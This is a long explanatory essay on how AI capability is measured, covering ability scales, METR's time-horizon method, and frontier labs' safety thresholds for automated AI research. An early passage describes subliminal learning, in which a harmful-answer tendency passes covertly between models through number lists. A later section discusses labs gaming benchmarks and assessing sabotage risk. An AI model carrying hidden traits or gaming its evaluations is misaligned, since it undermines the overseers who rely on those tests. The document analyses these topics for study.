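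Neither main scale would show the change from six minutes to 40. Morris and colleagues compare results, so a correct answer counts the same with or without written working. On the ten-ability scale, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 had full marks for holding short texts in working memory. Testers could fix this omission fairly easily by forbidding both people and models to write, since people can do mental arithmetic. The scales leave out the ability to work without writing because it hardly matters when comparing people, who can do only a little arithmetic in their heads.

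### Traits, copies and a proof

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a way for language models to pass on traits that has no human counterpart. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Then they trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. A tendency to give harmful answers passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

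A human teacher can't pass on a love of owls by dictating numbers, so the scale of Morris and colleagues would presumably rate the effect as superhuman, though that is a strange description of something the models don't do on purpose. The ten-ability scale doesn't cover it. Legg and Hutter's formula wouldn't count it either, because the model earns no reward for it. All of these scales rate how well one system does tasks, whereas this effect depends on how two systems are related and how they were trained. A developer who wants to know whether it has happened has to examine where the training data came from.

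Copying causes a different problem, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same knowledge and skills. Suppose a single copy has a 0.1% chance of solving a hard problem, and a computer can check each answer. If the copies' attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 copies and more than 99% for 5,000. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller, but even a much smaller gain would matter.

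None of this affects the score of a single copy. A tester could instead treat all 5,000 as one system, which is close to Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate the whole system, including its tools. But then it isn't obvious whom to compare it with. Both main scales use individual adults. A large company might be a fairer comparison for 5,000 coordinated copies, but nobody has published percentiles for how well companies do mathematics.

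Mathematics also provides the clearest example of an ability beyond the top of both scales. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), guided the approach until the model got far ahead of him near the end. The proof, released on 20 November, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

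On the ten-ability scale, this would add nothing to the 10 points that GPT-5 already had for school and college mathematics. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, it would be good evidence for level 5 in mathematics, the level that Stockfish has in chess. Neither scale has a higher score for a system that could settle such a conjecture in an afternoon without help.

The proof is unlike human work in its form as well as its difficulty. At one line per second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 working days to read it. But length alone is a poor measure of what the system can do. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version posted five days later, which has only 76,000 lines and would take the same reader less than three days. A task-based definition avoids these problems because it can name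 the theorem and require a proof that Lean accepts, whether or not any person could have found the proof or has the patience to read it.

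## Measuring AI by human working time: METR's time horizon

A percentile scale stops rising once a system outscores everyone in the human sample, but working time has no maximum because tasks can always be longer. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, therefore measures models in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's running time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

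### From test results to a time horizon

METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. If one person takes 32 minutes and another takes 128, the length is √(32 × 128) = 64 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 80. An AI model then tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

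Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

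h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Take five invented tasks, each of which a model attempts eight times.

| Task | Human time | Successes out of 8 | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a setting in a file | 4 minutes | 8 | 99% |
| Write a script that renames photos | 16 minutes | 7 | 90% |
| Fix a bug in a small program | 64 minutes | 4 | 50% |
| Add a feature to a web shop | 256 minutes | 1 | 10% |
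| Speed up a physics simulation | 1,024 minutes | 0 | 1% |

These results are most probable when h = 64 minutes and β = 1.58. The 80% horizon is then 64 × (1/4)^(1/1.58), or about 27 minutes. METR's actual calculation also gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks.

A single failure can change the result considerably. If the model had failed once on the four-minute task, the best-fitting curve would be flatter, with a 50% horizon of 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 16. Improving a model's results can also shorten its 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the steeper curve reached 50% at a shorter task length.

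A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can still succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who wants to hand over a particular two-hour job would learn more from having the model try it twice than from the horizon.

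### From two seconds to a working week

The original study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 took people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Kwa and colleagues used them to measure early models that couldn't do anything longer. Another 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, with eight hours allotted to each. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no usable attempt.

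In the revised version of the paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. Extending this trend, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029.

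In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. A contract with a three-hour threshold would have excluded GPT-5 on the old tasks and included it on the new ones.

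| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are the January figures. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had lengthened its horizon estimates for recent models by up to about a quarter. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In January she expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

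METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year.

### Running out of long tasks

To establish that a model's horizon is 20 hours, a tester needs plenty of tasks longer than that, including many that the model fails. The January set had no task over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of all the tasks, so it had few failures to show where its ability ended.

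In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its page of measurements, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The interval for the model's horizon ran from about one eight-hour day to almost seven such days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI and the software business, follows METR's notice and leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend, so the strongest models did not affect its estimate of how fast models were improving.

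Writing longer tasks is an obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. By the time the tasks are ready, models may also have mastered them.

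Fewer people can complete the longer tasks, too, as a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The other attempts failed because people gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A task described as taking a person eight hours is therefore one that took eight hours for the people who completed it.

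*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the November chart, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that developers can train models on anything a computer can score. Thomas Kwa says in a note for METR (2026) that a test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability even slightly.

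Research also includes work that no computer can score. For the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Such results depend on the marker's judgement, and testers can collect only as many as experts have time for.

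METR has been trying other approaches. In a test called MirrorCode, AI agents had to rebuild existing programs, including one with 16,000 lines of code, which they succeeded in rebuilding. METR's Chinese-language research page, *研究*, describes such tasks as weeks of work. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers. Most said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR is sceptical of figures that large.

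Another approach replaces time with money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Suppose $1,000 spent on an agent makes a program 5% faster, while $1,000 of an engineer's time makes it 3% faster. With $100,000, the agent achieves 10% and engineers achieve 20%. The expenditure horizon lies between the two budgets. This measure records degrees of success, so it can separate two models that would both pass or both fail a task. But it still compares AI with humans, so if engineers' pay doubled, the horizon would rise even if no model had improved.

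### Whose hours?

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they are new to the code they work on. When Kwa and colleagues gave them real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 100 minutes to six hours. The models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times.

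This makes the horizon a reasonable guide to what a company could give a newly hired freelancer to do, but a poor guide to replacing an employee who has worked on the same system for years. A law that refers to "a task that takes a professional eight hours" would need to specify how well the professional knows the job, because that can change the time by more than a factor of ten.

The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which probably lengthens the horizons of the best models. When METR tried to correct for this, those horizons shrank by around 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

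### Programmers who won't work without AI

The measure also needs people who work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. METR discovered this in a separate series of trials testing whether AI speeds up programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, using tools from early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI.

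METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI then saves her 20% of her time. If she keeps those four out of the trial to be sure of using AI on them, the trial finds no saving. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its data suggested, and that the method had become unreliable. Many developers were also running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer very informative.

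The old measurements still show how long those people took, but every longer task needs new ones. If testers let people use AI, a task that took eight hours may take two, and a model that can only just complete it will seem to have a quarter of its former horizon. Forbidding AI could make the horizon seem longer, since programmers who are out of practice at working without AI may take more time than earlier programmers did. METR could pay people to keep in practice, but their times would reflect a way of working that has become rare.

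### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that take people seconds, including simple spatial reasoning problems, but can quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time. The time horizon is useful only if human time still predicts fairly well which tasks a model will fail.

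Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI mainly from which models had solved it, then compared the estimates with the human times. Over the whole range, longer tasks were harder for models, roughly as METR's formula assumes, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

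Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not increase with length among longer tasks as it does among the present ones. It could level off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, in which case a small improvement in the models would greatly lengthen their horizons. It could also rise steeply, and horizons would then barely grow despite real progress.

Outside software, human time can be a much worse guide to AI success. METR found little connection between the two for questions about videos. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes when making coffee in the real world.

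Even within AI companies, horizons for ordinary work are much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. One reason may be that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a separate study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

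The measure only partly covers abilities beyond the human range. A task that nobody has completed has no human completion time. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, so METR's method couldn't have given it a length. METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI system gets no credit for finishing them all in a morning.

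### The trend and the threshold

Defenders of the time horizon can point out that it has no built-in maximum. A test score can't exceed 100%, but a horizon can go from a week to a year, and METR's tasks saturated in 2026 because of a shortage of tasks, not a limit of the scale. Time also has a true zero, so 32 hours is exactly twice 16. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that twice the horizon need not mean twice the capability, since no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found supports this objection. Kwa similarly warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work a company can automate.

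People outside the field can also understand an hour of work without training in statistics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the chart, but quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Because hours of work are so familiar, though, many readers mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI system can work alone.

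The best evidence for the measure is that the trend has held when the tasks changed. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though its estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons also grow exponentially on other sets of tasks, but not always at the same rate. On one popular collection of real software problems, they doubled about every 70 days.

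The main reply to the charge that developers can game the measure is that a company could probably lengthen one model's horizon, but it couldn't easily produce six years of growth across several developers' models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the results for the best models depended heavily on 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. When METR removed the public tasks for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, although Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

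The trend is robust partly because growth has been so fast. If every horizon METR has published were ten times too long, the error would equal about 3.3 doublings. Models would then reach any given horizon 23 months later than the chart suggests if horizons double every seven months, or a year later if they double every 3.6 months. A forecaster can tolerate that error, but a company whose duties begin at a 40-hour horizon can't, because it has to know whether its present model has reached 40 hours. Specifying the tasks, the people and the success rate in advance would remove much of the ambiguity from such a rule. But a company that had written its rule around the tasks of January 2026 could never have measured a 40-hour horizon properly, since none of those tasks took longer than 30 hours.

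## Safety thresholds written as human jobs: automated AI research

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model could have and the safeguards each one calls for. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for filters on answers and precautions against theft for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The companies test new models for the listed abilities to determine which safeguards they need.

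AI research is on the list because an AI that did it well might improve AI so quickly that the other dangers arrived before anyone had prepared for them. The companies can't test for that outcome directly. For an early checkpoint, Anthropic used software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, a measure of task length like METR's time horizon. The companies mostly defined the more serious thresholds by describing a human job.

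### A researcher, an assistant and a team

Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024. It applied to a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or greatly speed up effective scaling, which is the growth in training compute combined with the gains from better algorithms. In March 2025 the company split these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. A model at AI R&D-4 needed the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. AI R&D-5 would need much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail.

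The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The framework calls for tighter security at High and, at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

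Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. In the February 2025 version, a model reaches one if its use leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the other if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. The first version, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of acceleration, which is easier to check than "substantially accelerating".

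The model that helps people most may not be one that can replace them. Suppose a model triples the output of everyone who uses it but can't organise a week's work by itself. It might well reach OpenAI's High level, which depends on the effect on researchers who keep their jobs, but it would not reach Anthropic's AI R&D-4, because it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher.

### Sixteen members of staff

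Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against its AI R&D-4 threshold in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. The model had saturated most of the automated tests Anthropic used to show that a model was below the threshold. One test involves speeding up low-level code for AI chips. The model made the code 427 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had equated with 40 hours of expert work.

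The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher in their field, immediately or after three months of improving the software around the model. Eleven said this was unlikely even after three months of improvements, three said it was likely after them, and two thought the model could do it already. Some of these last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. According to the system card, each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

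Mowshowitz wonders whether the follow-up reminded people how important it was not to say yes. The follow-up also went to the five who had said yes, so it could lower the count but not raise it. The survey also asked whether replacement was more likely than not, so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and a 40% chance would be far too high for that.

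Sixteen people are also a small sample. If one researcher in six believed the model could replace a beginner, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time, since (5/6)^16 is about 0.05.

METR (2026) made similar criticisms of the company's February risk report, which also used a staff survey. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer choices were coarse, and people find such things hard to estimate. It also criticized how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

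Staff comments suggest why the job was a difficult standard to apply. Several respondents said that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and that with some guidance it sometimes finished a beginner's week-long task in less than a day. But it struggled to manage such a task by itself, change plans when it learned something new, and find simple solutions. A human beginner who worked that fast would probably have these other skills too, so the job title is a reasonable summary of a person's abilities but a poor one of the model's.

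Anthropic (2026) admitted on 10 February that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The decision to rule it out had few immediate consequences, because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections and Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the threshold would have required.

### From the job to the pace of progress

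Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher and replaced both thresholds with one for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company revised this wording twice in the next five months.

| Version | Date | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, or dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
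| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The same two conditions, as separate thresholds |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, explicitly not the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

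The April revision settled whether "two years of progress in one" meant AI improving twice as fast or researchers getting twice as much done. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 staff survey was that the model had doubled productivity. If that estimate was right, the model met the threshold under the productivity reading before version 3.0 came into force.

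The July revision dealt with a different case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose discoveries become harder, and progress would fall to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools make up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Version 3.4 doesn't count this as reaching the threshold, because Anthropic wants to identify the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is a sensible reading of the danger, but it means that AI could be doing most of the research while the company remained below the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

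The consequences of crossing the threshold changed too. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 and later versions separate the company's own plans, such as keeping central records of all important AI development work, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone, but it does promise to delay development if necessary when it has a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

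### What 80% of a job amounts to

A model can do most of a job without speeding up progress very much. Take a researcher and an AI that can do 80% of her tasks. If f is the share of her time that those tasks used to take, and the AI makes them s times faster, her work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the tasks took 80% of her time and the AI does them instantly, the speed-up is 1/0.2, or five times. If she has to write instructions and check the results, so that this part of her work goes only four times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.2), or 2.5 times. If the AI takes over the short tasks, which filled only half her time, she can work at most twice as fast as before.

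Kwa (2026) applies this reasoning to a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The estimate is lower than eightfold because coding is only part of research.

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress in proportion either, because they need computing power for their experiments and because part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's policy describes a normal year in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold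 that year, which would normally take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. With a fixed amount of computing power, algorithms then improve in proportion to the square root of labour, so tripling their pace takes nine times as much labour. An AI that instantly did 80% of every researcher's work would provide five times as much. Algorithms would improve √5, or about 2.2, times as fast, and the gain for the year would be

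3 × 3^2.24 ≈ 35

That is about 1.6 times the normal pace. To double the pace, the AI would have to do the work that fills 89% of the researchers' time. Doubling the researchers' productivity would raise the pace by only about a fifth.

The square root is a rough assumption, and other assumptions would give different results. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour at first, and perhaps tenfold after some months, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times.

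Such self-reports are hard to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the claim means the company would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The group thought this very unlikely. The technical workers METR surveyed reported a median threefold gain in speed, considerably more than the gain they reported in the value of their work.

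### The measurements of November 2026

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

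The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors.

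It is unclear whether a threshold of double the rate of progress has been crossed when the best estimate is 1.9 times and the interval includes both 1.5 and 2.8. Cotra, who took no part in her colleagues' assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July.

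OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If 30% of the tasks were monitoring and 70% were serving code, the agents would complete 41%. With equal numbers of each, the same agents would complete 52%. Researchers who learn which tasks agents are good at will give them more of those tasks, so better delegation can account for part of a rise in the average.

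These figures also don't establish whether OpenAI's models have the effect of a mid-career assistant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A mid-career engineer who needed help that often would probably lose her job. But agents can work on 20 tasks at once and through the night, so they could have a larger effect on a research team than she would, even with a worse success rate.

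### How the job changes

Better surveys can't stop the entry-level threshold from ageing, because the job changes as models take over parts of it. Suppose a junior researcher in 2024 spent 60% of her time on code, 20% on choosing experiments and 20% on interpreting results. A new model then takes over all the coding, which is 60% of the job by the 2024 description. Her employer gives her more experiments to choose and interpret. Her job now consists only of work the model can't do, so by the new description the model does none of it.

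The same can happen with every later model. AI could gradually take over nearly all research without ever being able to replace a junior researcher as the job exists at the time. If the company stops hiring juniors, nobody will hold the job that the threshold refers to.

OpenAI's 2024 baseline prevents this, since an assistant's effect on the research of 2024 means the same in 2026 as in 2030. But the effect becomes harder to measure each year. A researcher who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI, and one who was already there has to remember how much she got done before she had agents. If the company took her agents away for a month, she would be out of practice at working without them. She also has more computing power for her experiments now, so any increase in her output since 2024 would include some of the effect of that extra power as well as the effect of AI. A company could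 preserve the baseline by timing its staff on a fixed set of tasks while they still work without AI, although the set would cover only the research that people did at the time.

The pace of progress is easier to preserve than a job, because old models still exist and testers can run them on new tests. In principle, anyone with access to the models could estimate in 2035 how fast AI improved from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 no longer uses those dates. It compares current progress with the pace Anthropic would expect, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen, "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so somebody has to decide when AI's contributions became significant.

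The choice of baseline can determine whether progress exceeds the threshold. Suppose an index rose by 12 points a year during METR's reference period, would have risen by 10 without AI tools, and now rises by 23. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was in the reference period, and 2.3 times as fast as it would have been then without AI. Only the second figure is above the threshold, but it depends on the 10-point rise, which nobody can observe directly.

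### Who decides, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI each assess their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the models. In April 2025 it found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any category.

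A company has an incentive to delay deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, since crossing it can bring new costs and perhaps delays. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must also obtain an external review if a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model is above the threshold, so a late decision also postpones the review. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to order a review without waiting for that decision. METR's work in the autumn also took place before Anthropic had announced any decision.

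Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much room there is for judgement close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version with the private one that METR read. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic could accurately have described that figure as "about two", which would have given readers a very different impression.

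The decision came on 10 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

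This looks like a company deciding early, against the usual incentive, but a prospectus creates other incentives, because a company can be liable for leaving out a serious risk and some investors will see faster progress as a reason to buy. Counting expected progress allows safeguards to be in place before the models that need them, whereas a survey about a finished model comes too late for that. But it also makes the threshold even harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what Anthropic expects of its unreleased models.

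## Definitions by task: driving automation levels and cyber tests

Anthropic first defined its threshold for automated research as the ability to do a junior employee's job, then as a rate of progress, and found both hard to measure. A rule can avoid such comparisons by specifying a task that the system must perform. Engineers have classified self-driving technology by the tasks it performs since 2014, and OpenAI defines its most serious cyber threshold by what a model's attacks could achieve.

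### Who does the driving

SAE International, a US engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). The standard bases these levels on the "dynamic driving task", everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to other traffic, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and route.

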